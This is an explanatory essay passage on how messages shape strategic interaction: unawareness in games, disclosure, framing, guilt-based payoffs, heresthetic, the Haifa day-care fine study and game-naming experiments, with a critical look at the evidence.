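Game theorists draw an interaction that unfolds over time as a tree, which branches wherever somebody has a choice. Heifetz and colleagues start with the full tree and add smaller versions of it, each with some branches missing. For each point where a player has to move, they specify which tree that player has in mind. A player with a smaller tree in mind uses it both to choose her best action and to predict the others' choices, so she can't imagine someone else planning a move that she is unaware of.

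Halpern and Rêgo (2007) proposed a different construction in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*. As they explain in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), it consists of a collection of games, one of which describes the interaction as an all-knowing observer would. At each move, a rule specifies which game the player making that move believes to be the true one. This resembles a hypergame, except that a player's game can grow during play.

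An ordinary Nash equilibrium makes little sense here, because a player can't choose a best reply to moves she has never thought of. In Halpern and Rêgo's generalised version, each player has a separate strategy for each game she might at some point believe she is playing. Anna counts as two decision makers, one before she hears of the contract and one after, and each does as well as she can in the game as she sees it.

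This also affects threats. Suppose Anna wants to deter Ben by committing in advance to a retaliation that would hurt her too. In a standard game, she could have a computer program carry out her whole plan without her. Rêgo and Halpern point out that a player who may become aware of new moves cannot do this, because the program would have no instructions for moves she hadn't thought of when she wrote it. She will have to revise her plan, and if she can do that, Ben has less reason to believe her threat.

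### Why nobody can take back a mention

Both constructions assume that players do not forget. One of the formal conditions in *Self-Confirming Games* (Schipper, 2017) is that a player never expects to become unaware of a course of events she can currently imagine. People do forget things, but the assumption seems reasonable within a single conversation.

Mentioning a possibility is different from making a claim about it. Suppose a friend tells Anna that Ben is probably going to leave her with all the work, and later admits that he made it up. If Anna had already considered that Ben might do this, she can return to her earlier estimate. If she hadn't, the retraction doesn't restore her original view of the game, because she now sees a choice of Ben's that she didn't see before and has to give it some probability. Ben can also introduce the idea by denying it, as when he says, quite sincerely,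 "I would never leave you with all the work."

In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), Schipper distinguishes learning, which discards possibilities, from discovery, which adds them. In his main example, an employer can do a job herself or delegate it. She knows of two actions the employee could take, and delegating is better for her in either case. The employee has a third action that she has not thought of. He takes it because it gives him a payoff of 10, and she is left with nothing. Both acted rationally given what they knew, but they will never play the same game again, because the employer now knows about the third action and will do the job herself next time.

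Schipper calls such a game self-destroying. A person can profit from another's unawareness in this way only once, because doing so reveals the option. Schipper proves that if people keep playing rationally and keep discovering things, they eventually reach a game that produces no more surprises. Even then, they may understand the game differently from one another, because some options never come to light if nobody has a reason to use them.

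### What people infer from a mention, and from silence

Someone who tells you about an option usually has a reason. Heifetz and colleagues argue that a player who learns of an option this way should look for a motive that explains why the other player told her, and use it to predict what he will do next. If Anna brings up the contract, Ben can infer that she probably means to sign it, since she gains nothing from mentioning it otherwise.

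Silence is different, because a person who is unaware of an option doesn't know that anyone has kept quiet about it. Heifetz and colleagues illustrate this with two friends choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both go to Bach, the first friend gets a payoff of 3 and the second gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, these payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different concerts, both get 0. There is also a Mozart concert, which the second friend would prefer whatever the first does. If both go there, the first gets 2 and the second gets 6.

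In one version, the Mozart concert is in a distant town, and the second friend can only get there if the first lends him her car. If she keeps it, he knows she could have had a payoff of 2 by lending it, so she must be hoping for 3, which she can only get at the Bach concert. He therefore goes to the Bach concert too, and she gets 3.

In the other version, the Mozart concert is in their own town but the second friend has never heard of it. If the first friend says nothing about it, he doesn't know that she has given anything up, so he can't work out where she is going. She might end up with 3, 1 or 0. If she thinks he will choose Bach with probability q, going to Bach gives her 3q on average. Telling him about the Mozart concert would give her 2, so saying nothing and going to Bach is better for her only if q is above two thirds. Hiding an option and openly withholding it can therefore have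 different results, even though the other person can't use it in either case.

Unawareness also weakens a well-known argument that sellers will voluntarily disclose the quality of their products. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, illustrate the argument with restaurants that receive hygiene grades from A to F. A restaurant with an A will put its grade in the window. Customers can then infer that a restaurant without a sign has a B at best, so restaurants with a B will display their grade too. The same reasoning applies to every grade except perhaps the lowest. But it assumes that customers know about the grades, and a customer who doesn't will infer nothing from a missing sign.

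The owner of a fairly good restaurant may do better by not displaying its quality grade. In Halpern and Piermont's example, restaurants have quality 1, 2 or 3, which is also what a meal there is worth to the customer. He initially thinks these qualities have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so he expects a meal to be worth 7/4. Suppose a restaurant of quality 2 displays its grade, and he has never heard of the grading system. If he understands the grade correctly, he will value the meal at 2. But he may assume that there are only two grades and that this is the lower one, covering qualities 1 and 2. Quality 1 is then twice as likely as quality 2, so he values the meal at 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, which is less than if he had seen no grade. The owner should therefore display the grade only if he is confident enough that customers will understand both the grade and the grading system.

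Competition can sometimes make up for what individual senders leave out. Heifetz and colleagues mention two models by other researchers. In one, an insurer does not always tell customers about every risk that matters to them. In the other, rival election candidates who can target individual voters produce the same results as if voters had been aware of all the issues.

### How beliefs change when awareness grows

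A person who becomes aware of a new possibility has to give it some of the probability she had assigned to the others. Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they call reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, the old possibilities keep their relative likelihoods when new ones are added, just as the remaining possibilities do when ordinary updating rules some out.

Suppose a passenger thinks her train is late because of the weather (60 percent) or a signal fault (40 percent). Then somebody mentions that thieves sometimes steal the copper cables along the line. If she gives this a probability of 20 percent, then under the rule she should lower the other two to 48 and 32 percent, so that the weather is still one and a half times as likely as a signal fault. But the rule doesn't determine whether she should give cable theft 20 percent or 2 percent, so a sender who brings up a new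 possibility can have some influence on how likely she thinks it is.

Halpern and Piermont object that discovering one's own unawareness can itself be evidence. Suppose Ben refuses to sign the contract, and Anna thinks it four times as likely that he is being foolish as that he has a good reason. She then learns that such contracts can have tax consequences, which had never occurred to her. She doesn't know whether they apply to Ben. Under reverse Bayesianism, she would keep the ratio at four to one. But she has learned that she did not fully understand the situation, which makes it more likely that Ben knows something she doesn't.

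The objection applies to people who realise that there may be things they haven't thought of. Halpern and Piermont use placeholders to represent possibilities that a person suspects but cannot describe. When the person becomes aware of a new possibility, she decides which placeholder it corresponds to, and this may change her other beliefs.

### Mentioning moves in a board game

Lascarides and Guhe (2018), in *Persuasion with Limited Sight*, tested whether people change their plans when somebody merely mentions a future move. The 49 participants all knew *The Settlers of Catan*, a board game in which players collect resources, trade them and build settlements. The game is too complicated for anyone to think through to the end. In each of a series of positions, participants first said what they wanted to build next. An opponent then offered them a trade that would take away something they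 needed for this plan. In about half of cases, chosen at random, the opponent also said what the trade would make possible, for instance "then you can build a city".

Lascarides and Guhe report that participants accepted 22 percent of the offers without such an addition and 33 percent of those with one. These averages count the offers about building more than once. Counting each offer in their results once gives 24 and 39 percent, a larger effect than they report. The statistical test treats the answers as independent although they came from only 49 people, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

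Messages about using the new resource in a further trade produced the largest relative increase in acceptance, from 7 to 25 percent. Messages about blocking another player's road raised acceptance only from 38 to 50 percent. Lascarides and Guhe suggest that players could easily see the chance to block on the board and had probably considered it already, whereas the further trade required some calculation. We would expect this difference if the messages worked by drawing attention to neglected options, but Lascarides and Guhe thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

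Mentioning a move swayed experienced players about as much as less experienced ones. Players who had played at least 15 games accepted 14 percent of offers when no move was mentioned and 27 percent when one was, compared with 31 and 43 percent for less experienced players. Lascarides and Guhe think experts may be better able to work out what a newly mentioned move is worth, while novices fall back on distrusting their opponent.

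All the participants knew the rules, so they knew such moves existed and had at most left them out of their planning. Some may also have taken the message as a recommendation, although an opponent's recommendation should not count for much in a game only one player can win.

### A true statement that rules out the worst case

Messages can also change a decision by removing possibilities. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a cautious player, A, who does not know how B will behave. The worst result a move could have is its guaranteed payoff, and A chooses the move with the highest guaranteed payoff. This is called the maximin rule.

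In the opening example, A goes left or right, and B then chooses between two replies. The last column shows what B would do if he pursued only his own interests.

| A's move | A's payoff, depending on B's reply | Guaranteed payoff | B's actual reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 or 2 | 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |
| Right | 1 or 3 | 1 | A gets 3, B gets 2 |

Without communication, A goes right because it guarantees her 1. B then chooses the reply that gives her 3 and him 2. Now suppose B truthfully tells her, before she moves, how he would reply if she went left. This rules out the possibility that she gets 0 by going left. Going left now guarantees her 2, so she does. Her guaranteed payoff has risen from 1 to 2, but her actual payoff has fallen from 3 to 2, while B's has risen from 2 to 3.

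B has said nothing false about going left, but he hasn't told A what he would do if she went right. If she asked him and got an honest answer, she would compare 2 on the left with 3 on the right and go right after all. The trick also depends on the disclosure ruling out the reply on the left that gives her 0. If B had preferred that reply, telling her so would not have made going left more attractive.

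Artemov and Prud'homme's theorem concerns longer games in which A and B take turns, each moving n times and choosing between two options at every move. Such a game has 4ⁿ endings. They call a path through the game possible if A would want to follow it at each of her moves once she knew what B would do along it. They prove that B can bring about any possible path with at most n disclosures. If each player moves ten times, the game has more than a million endings, but B needs at most ten true statements to bring about any possible path.

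The proof is short, because B moves only n times on any path and has to announce each of those moves at most once. B still cannot always get what he wants. In an example with 16 endings, which give A payoffs from 0 to 15, only those worth 10, 11, 14 and 15 to her lie at the end of a possible path. She could guarantee herself 10 before B said anything, and B can never push her below such a guarantee, because ruling out some of his replies cannot make her worst case worse. B may also struggle to find his best path, because the number of candidates grows as fast as the number of endings. He also has to keep his word. In the opening example he only reveals what he would have done anyway, but in general he may have to commit to moves he would not otherwise have made.

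The result depends on A's use of the maximin rule. If she knew B's payoffs and trusted him to act on them, she would predict both of his replies in the opening example and learn nothing new from the disclosure. If she instead thought his two replies equally likely, going left would be worth 1 to her before the disclosure and going right would be worth 2. The disclosure would raise the value of going left to 2, making her indifferent between the two. Artemov and Prud'homme expect similar results with other decision rules, but they leave this to future work. They call B the manipulator, though whether a truthful disclosure counts as manipulation depends on how one defines the term.

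### Teaching a distinction

People can also have a possibility in mind without distinguishing its different forms. *Information Design with Frame Choice* (Evsyukova, Innocenti and Lomys, 2024) extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory of persuasion to such people. In the paper's model, the sender first decides whether to teach the receiver a distinction and then designs the evidence.

In their example, a bank adviser wants a household to take a floating-rate loan instead of a fixed-rate one. Interest rates have a 30 percent chance of staying low, a 65 percent chance of rising a little and a 5 percent chance of rising sharply. Compared with the fixed-rate loan, the floating-rate loan is worth 1 to the household if rates stay low, −1 if they rise a little and −10 if they rise sharply. The household distinguishes only between low and high rates. The adviser can explain that there are two kinds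 of high rate or not mention it. Like the prosecutor, he then commits to a rule for when he will recommend the floating-rate loan.

If he explains the distinction, his best strategy is to recommend the floating rate always when rates will stay low, in 6 of every 13 cases when they will rise a little, and never when they will rise sharply. The household then takes the floating rate 60 percent of the time. Like the judge, the household gains nothing from the advice on average.

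Without the explanation, the outcome depends on what the household imagines when it thinks of high rates. If it imagines only a small rise, it doesn't consider what the adviser would recommend before a sharp one, so he can recommend the floating rate before every sharp rise. He can also recommend it slightly more often before small rises, because the household now overestimates the chance that rates will stay low. The household takes the floating rate 70 percent of the time, including every time this costs it 10.

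Evsyukova and colleagues work through examples of two other households, which differ only in what they picture. The last two columns show each household's average payoff, calculated with the adviser's more accurate probabilities.

| What the household pictures as "high rates" | Takes floating rate if not taught | Takes it if taught | Adviser's choice | Payoff if not taught | Payoff if taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
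| A small rise | 70% | 60% | Says nothing | −0.55 | 0 |
| Mostly a small rise, partly a sharp one | 57% | 60% | Teaches | +0.03 | 0 |
| A sharp rise | 100% | 60% | Says nothing | −0.85 | 0 |

The second household gives some weight to a sharp rise whenever it thinks of high rates, so it fears them and is hard to persuade to take the floating rate. The adviser therefore tells it, truthfully, that most rises are small. The household then understands its situation better, but it also takes the floating rate more often when doing so is a mistake. The third household thinks of high rates as a disaster that almost never happens, and takes the floating rate without any persuasion.

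In general, the adviser teaches the distinction if doing so makes persuasion unnecessary or makes the household more likely to follow his recommendation. His decision does not depend on whether the household benefits.

Evsyukova and colleagues conclude that laws requiring advisers to explain such distinctions could harm the people they are meant to protect. In this example, the second household would lose only 0.03 on average under such a law, while the first would gain 0.55 and the third 0.85. They also consider how well off each household believes itself to be. By that measure the third household loses, because it expected a payoff of 0.45 before the explanation and expects 0 after it. But it expected 0.45 only because it was 95 percent sure that rates would stay low, when the real probability was 30 percent.

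That degree of overconfidence results from a special assumption. Psychologists have found that people often give an event a higher probability when somebody spells out the different ways it could happen. Evsyukova and colleagues model this by making the household's initial probability of high rates a weighted average of the probabilities of a small and a sharp rise, instead of their sum. The third household's probability of high rates therefore jumps from 5 to 70 percent as soon as the adviser explains the difference. They chose this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, and few real households would change their minds so much after hearing that rates can rise by different amounts.

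## How can a message change what is at stake?

The bank adviser can change how likely a household thinks a sharp rise in interest rates is, but the household dislikes high payments as much as it did before. Other messages change the payoffs. Suppose Ben is going to do his part of the project, so Anna would get 5 by leaving him with the work. Her 5 might consist of 6 for her own advantage, minus 1 for the harm to their friendship, which she scores at −2 but gives a weight of only one half. A friend who wants her to do her share could say any of these things:

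| What the friend says | What changes | Anna's payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 6 − ½ × 2 = 5 |
| "The client will find out and hire someone else next time." | Her own advantage drops from 6 to 3 | 3 − ½ × 2 = 2 |
| "Think how much Ben's friendship means to you." | The weight of the friendship rises from ½ to 2 | 6 − 2 × 2 = 2 |
| "You'd be taking advantage of someone who trusts you." | She would feel guilt, which costs her 3 | 6 − ½ × 2 − 3 = 2 |

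Each message lowers Anna's payoff for not cooperating below the 3 she gets by cooperating. Someone who saw only what she did could not tell which message had influenced her. But the messages can mislead her in different ways. The claim about the client could be false, and she could check it. No fact settles how much a friendship should matter, although she may later decide that she gave it too much or too little weight. Her guilt is misplaced if she never owed Ben anything.

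### When both would feel guilty

Suppose Anna and Ben both come to feel guilt that costs them 3 if they defect while the other cooperates. Their original game then changes in two cells:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Anna defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Guilt makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched to defecting would get 2 instead of 3. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperating would get 0 instead of 1, so guilt doesn't guarantee cooperation. As when shame lowered her payoff by the same amount, Anna should cooperate only if she thinks Ben is more than 50 percent likely to cooperate.

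With a guilt cost of g, cooperating is better for her only if she thinks the probability that Ben will cooperate is above 1/(g − 1). If g is below 2, defecting is always better. At g = 5, she must think the probability is above 25 percent.

If both players understood the game, making only Anna feel guilty would not get her to cooperate. Ben would still do better by defecting whatever she did, so she would expect him to defect. She feels no guilt about defecting against someone who defects, so she would defect too. To get her to cooperate, a dishonest Ben therefore has to convince her that he would also feel guilty.

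### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

So far, Anna's guilt has lowered her payoff by 3, regardless of what Ben expected of her. But many people feel worse about letting someone down if that person was relying on them. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games in 1989 to describe such cases. In these games, a player's payoff can depend on what people believe as well as on what they do.

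Let b be Anna's estimate of how likely Ben thinks she is to cooperate, and suppose that guilt lowers her payoff by 3b if she defects on him. If he cooperates and she defects, she gets 5 − 3b. Her payoff is 5 if she thinks he was certain she would defect and 2 if she thinks he was certain she would cooperate, even though she does the same thing and he ends up with the same work. If she is sure that he will cooperate, she cooperates when b is above two thirds.

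In equilibrium, these beliefs must also be correct. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because b is then 1 and defecting would give her only 2. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because neither player expects the other to cooperate.

Ben can therefore change Anna's payoffs just by telling her what he expects, as when he says "I'm counting on you." In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor changes the judge's beliefs while her payoffs stay fixed, but in a psychological game payoffs depend on beliefs, so a message can change both. If Ben's trust makes Anna feel obliged to him, he also has a reason to claim more trust than he has, so she should discount what he says.

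The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips among tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation. It adds that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they want to do is seriously immoral.

### Winning a vote without changing anyone's mind about the bill

A sender can also change which of people's opinions about an outcome count, without changing the opinions themselves. William Riker, an American political scientist, invented the word heresthetic for winning by changing the structure of a choice. *Comment*, a response to one of his essays, quotes him describing this structure as one of "tastes and alternatives". Riker contrasted heresthetic with rhetoric because heresthetic depends little or not at all on persuading people.

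Suppose a council of five is voting on a bill and discusses only what it will cost. Two members think it will save money and three think it will waste money, so it loses by 3 to 2. Then a supporter points out that it will also affect local jobs. Here is how each member scores the bill, with a positive total meaning a vote in favour:

| Member | Cost | Local jobs | Total if only cost counts | Total if both count equally |
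|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | −2 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| 4 | −3 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

If jobs have weight w and cost has weight 1, the third member's total is −2 + 3w. This is positive when w is above two thirds, so she switches and the bill passes 3 to 2. She still thinks the bill is as expensive as before. A rhetorical approach would have been to try to convince her that the bill cost less than she thought.

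The losers can do the same thing. Suppose they point out that the bill would pollute a river, which the second member scores at −3 and nobody else cares about. He switches once the river gets more than two thirds as much weight as cost, and the bill fails again. Nobody can easily remove the river from the debate either, for the same reason that nobody can take back the mention of an option.

This approach relies on attitudes people already have. The third member could switch only because she already cared about jobs. *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (Policy & Politics, 2018) recommends that, when persuasion fails, policymakers present the policy in a way that appeals to latent attitudes in its favour. Drew, Endo and Noguchi give similar advice to people who want to merge local governments. They argue that good timing and control over which considerations come up can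 make disputes about the evidence less prominent and weaken appeals to local identity. A campaign that follows this advice may win without showing that mergers save money.

Heresthetic also covers changes to the available alternatives. Riker and Evelyn Fink found an example in the ratification of the United States Constitution. Its supporters insisted on unconditional ratification but informally promised later amendments, which gave people who wanted amendments a reason not to vote against ratification.

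### Lincoln's question at Freeport

One of Riker's best-known cases is a debate between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas in Freeport, Illinois, in 1858. They were competing for a Senate seat, and everyone expected Douglas, a Democrat, to run for president two years later. Lincoln asked him whether the people of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery before statehood. Douglas would lose voters in Illinois if he said no, and anger the southern Democrats he needed in 1860 if he said yes. He said yes and kept his seat. In 1860 the Democrats split into a northern and a southern party, and Lincoln became president with about 40 percent of the vote.

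Riker saw this as part of a longer effort. The Democrats had held northern and southern voters together on economic questions, and their opponents kept losing on them. Slavery divided the Democrats, so their opponents had reason to make elections about slavery. As in the council vote, the opponents found a consideration on which members of the winning side disagreed.

Gerry Mackie challenges this and many of Riker's other readings of history in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He argues that the conflict over slavery was real and long-standing, and that losing politicians did not introduce it to break up a majority.

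The Freeport story has other weaknesses. Douglas replied that Lincoln had heard him give the same answer a hundred times, and Douglas had already fallen out with southern Democrats over slavery in Kansas. The Democratic split may not have decided the election either. Even if all the votes for Lincoln's three rivals had gone to one candidate, Lincoln would still have won a majority in the Electoral College, though a united party might have attracted more votes.

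We know each member's scores in the council example because the scores are invented. Historians have to infer such scores from speeches and votes, and it can be hard to tell whether a politician made an issue important or it was becoming important anyway.

### A fine that increased lateness

The same problem arises in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that ran for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay if parents were late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced on their bulletin boards a fine of 10 shekels per child, then a little under three dollars, for parents who were ten or more minutes late. At the start of week 17, they cancelled the fine without explanation. The other four centres never had a fine.

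The averages below, calculated from the published figures, show how many late pick-ups each centre had per week.

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations, which correspond to two of the ways Anna's friend could influence her.

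The first is that parents learned something about the consequences of being late. Their contract gave the closing time but no penalty. A parent might have feared that the centre would eventually exclude her child if she was late too often. Suppose an extra half hour is worth 30 shekels to her, and she thinks taking it carries a 2 percent chance of exclusion, which would cost her 2,000. The expected cost is 40, so she comes on time. She then infers from the notice that a fine is the worst that can happen. She can now pay a fine of 10 for a half hour worth 30. After the fine ends, she still believes the centre is lenient, and lateness costs her nothing.

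The second explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Before, parents may have seen the teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse. Suppose this parent would have paid 40 shekels to avoid the guilt of abusing it. Once there was a price, she felt that she was buying a service, and people do not usually feel guilty about buying as much as they like. This explains why lateness increased, but we would expect the guilt to return when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

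They conclude that their data cannot refute either explanation. The weekly figures fit the first explanation well. Over the first four weeks of the fine, the average number of late pick-ups rose from 6.5 to 11.3, 14.2 and then 17.2, as if parents were gradually testing what they could get away with. But a new attitude to lateness could also take a few weeks to spread.

They describe another experiment in support of the second explanation. Students received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and some were also promised a bonus for each correct answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel did worse than those offered no bonus. The bonus may have made the task seem like a poorly paid job rather than a favour, though students may also have taken such a small amount to mean that the answers didn't matter much.

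*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports the opposite result in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began to fine late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from a monthly average of about 159 in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had involved parents in designing the scheme and justified the fine by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort.

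This fits both explanations. Parents learned from the threat of exclusion that a fine was not the worst that could happen, and the appeal on behalf of the staff gave them a reason to keep feeling guilty. The larger fines may also have been enough to deter them. Other changes may have contributed, since the comparison is between one year and the next in a single town.

Later survey experiments did not reproduce the Haifa result. Online participants who imagined being in the parents' position said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and this effect disappeared once the fine was removed. They showed very little sign of caring less about social obligations. However, people who are actually stuck at work may not act as they predict in a survey.

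### Two descriptions of the same operation

The Haifa notice changed what parents had to pay as well as what they thought. In other cases, a message changes only the description of the facts. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent fatality rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate.

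The usual interpretation is that the word "fatality" makes patients think about dying and give it more weight. If so, their choice depends on something that should not matter. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by exploiting this to steer her towards a better decision.

But the wording may also carry information. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, argues that a frame can be a kind of implicit testimony, in which case a rational person should respond to it. Suppose surgeons who favour an operation mention survival 80 percent of the time, and surgeons who have doubts mention it 40 percent of the time. If a patient thinks her surgeon is equally likely to be in either group, and he then mentions survival, she should raise her estimate that he favours the operation from one half to two thirds.

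When a surgeon chooses between two logically equivalent statements, such as a survival rate and a death rate, his patient can learn something from the choice because it depends on what he thinks. If he is reading from a standard form, the wording is no evidence of his opinion, and she would be wrong to rely on it. He can also mislead her by talking about survival when he has doubts, even if every number he gives her is true.

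### Can it be rational to respond to a frame?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that a framing effect can be rational even when the person knows that both descriptions refer to the same thing. In one of his examples, Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, cannot sail his fleet to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. He would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He has both preferences even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

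On the standard view, Agamemnon is inconsistent because he ranks one act both above and below the alternative. Bermúdez replies that people have reasons for their preferences, some of which they can see only from within a particular frame. Someone facing a complicated decision should try to appreciate all the reasons that bear on it, which may require looking at it in several ways. Any conflicting preferences he ends up with result from taking the decision seriously.

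He also thinks frames can help people do what they want to do. In a study he cites, children could have a small treat immediately or wait for a larger one. Those who thought of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those who thought of them as yummy and chewy.

One objection is that Agamemnon only has to weigh the good and bad aspects of a single act. Suppose obeying the goddess is worth 6, killing his daughter −8 and failing the fleet −5. The sacrifice looks better than failing the fleet if he thinks only about the goddess, and worse if he thinks only about his daughter. In total, the sacrifice is worth −2, so he should go ahead. If killing her were worth −12, the total would be −6 and he should refuse. Either way, his preferences are consistent, and once he has done the sum, a new description of the act gives him no reason to change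 his mind.

The objection assumes that he can put a number on killing his daughter. In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie sympathise with Bermúdez's conclusions but think they need a firmer basis. The standard theory treats preferences as complete, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or values them exactly equally. Sher and McKenzie consider this unrealistic. A person may value a mug at somewhere between $5 and $10 without having an exact price in mind. Or she may hold two conflicting values and have no higher principle for deciding between them, like the young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's example who must choose between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis.

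If neither option is better by her own values, she makes no mistake by choosing differently when the options are described differently. This defence works best for single choices. Someone who buys the mug for $9 because of one description and sells it for $6 because of another has lost $3, even though each price was within her range. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that repeated choices raise further problems.

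They also point out that a game may then have more than one correct table of payoffs. If Anna has never decided how much Ben's friendship weighs against her own advantage, defecting on him has no single value to her. It is worth 5 if the weight is one half and 2 if the weight is 2. A friend who reminds her of the friendship is then helping to settle a question she had left open, rather than correcting a mistake in her view of the game or introducing one. Someone with other interests could have settled it differently. The same applies to the third council member if she has no firm view on whether jobs matter more or less than two thirds as much as cost.

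### Which reasons are in view?

Franz Dietrich and Christian List have a theory of how preferences can change in this way while a person's deeper values stay the same. Only some of an option's properties motivate her at any given time. Her preferences depend on which properties currently motivate her and on a fixed ranking of combinations of properties.

The third council member, for example, might rank "expensive and creates jobs" above "neither", and "neither" above "expensive". If only the expense motivates her, she votes against the bill. If jobs motivate her too, she votes for it, even though her ranking is the same.

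According to the theory, if a new property starts to motivate someone, her preference between two options that both lack this property must stay the same. Suppose the council is also choosing between two bridge designs, neither of which would create local jobs. A speech about jobs should not affect which design the third member prefers. If it does, the speech must have influenced her in some other way, for example by making her think the speaker knows something about bridges.

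Hypergame theory gave no grounds for calling either game mistaken when a message changed what Anna wanted for herself. With a fixed ranking, one can at least ask what a person would prefer if every property she considers relevant motivated her at once. A message that brings up jobs in a debate about cost moves the council member closer to this preference, and a message that makes her forget about cost moves her further away, even if she votes for the bill in both cases. But Dietrich and List's theory leaves open which properties are relevant. It is also less useful for someone like Sartre's young man, who may have no settled ranking of a son's duties against a citizen's.

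## How can a message change the roles people see and what they expect of others?

The speech about local jobs gave the council member a reason to change her vote. People may also act differently when only the name of an interaction changes.

### One game with two names

In *The name of the game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) asked pairs of people to play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Half played it as the Community Game and half as the Wall Street Game, with the same choices and payoffs.

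The players in the first study were 48 male students at Stanford. The assistants in their dormitories had predicted who would cooperate, but these predictions were useless. Students cooperated about 35 percentage points more often when the game was called the Community Game. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate link between reputation and behaviour, but it would probably have detected one as strong as the effect of the name.

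A second study produced similar results with 40 trainee pilots in Israel, whose flight instructors had rated them. This time the game was called either the Kommuna Game or the Bursa Game ("bursa" is Hebrew for stock exchange). The people who rated the players underestimated how much the name would matter, and so did students who tried to predict the results without having played.

According to Johanna Mollerstrom, an economist who later repeated the experiment with colleagues, the pilots thought that others were more likely to cooperate in the Kommuna Game than in the Bursa Game. But even among pilots who expected cooperation in the first round, those in the Kommuna Game were more likely to cooperate than those in the Bursa Game. This suggests that the name changed something besides their expectations. However, the pilots had six more rounds to play, and those in the Bursa Game may have thought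 that cooperation would soon break down.

### Has the result held up?

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) collects the experiments on such names. The table shows those that compared a friendly name with a commercial or official one and for which the difference in cooperation is known. In groups of four, each person decided how much money to put into a common fund, and the last column compares the shares they contributed.

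| Names | Year | Group size | Participants | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community, Wall Street | 2004 | 2 | 48 | +34.6 |
| Community, Stock Exchange | 2009 | 4 | 93 | −0.5 |
| Community, Stock Market | 2012 | 2 | 448 | +18.5 |
| Teamwork, Paying Taxes | 2014 | 4 | 528 | +8.7 |
| Community, Banker | 2015 | 2 | 52 | −8.9 |
| Community, Stock Exchange | 2020 | 2 | 204 | +10.7 |

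The two smallest studies have the most extreme results, in opposite directions, so chance probably played a large part in both. The larger two-player studies suggest a real but smaller effect. The effect seems weaker in groups of four, where even the result with 528 people was not statistically significant. Four other experiments compared a named game with an unnamed one, and none found a significant difference. This may be because people supply their own associations when a game has no name. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* reports that these associations affect people in much the same way as a name does.

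The 2023 paper also describes a new experiment with 188 people in Zürich. Each member of a group of four received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point was worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. When people played once, they gave an average of 11.2 points in the Community Game and 11.5 in the Wall Street Game. They then played ten rounds in changing groups. Contributions started at similar levels but over the ten rounds averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game.

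Most of this difference came from people who had shown in an earlier test that they cared about others' payoffs. Their contributions fell only from 76 to 67 percent of their points in the Community Game, but from 49 to 29 percent in the Wall Street Game. The name may therefore matter more for whether cooperation lasts than for how it starts. But the researchers held only two sessions for each name, and people in the same session influenced one another, so one session that went badly by chance could have produced much of the difference.

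Giving a game a commercial name can even increase cooperation. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more when the game was called the Wall Street Game than when it was called the Community Game. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them.

### What could a name change?

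A name might change what people want. In a 1958 experiment, Morton Deutsch tried to change this openly through instructions. He told some players to consider themselves partners and take an interest in each other's welfare, and told others that their only motivation should be to win as much as they could for themselves. The word "community" may be a gentler way of telling people to act as partners.

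Alternatively, people may want the same things as before but expect something different of the other player. Anna may be no fonder of Ben in the Community Game but think he is more likely to cooperate.

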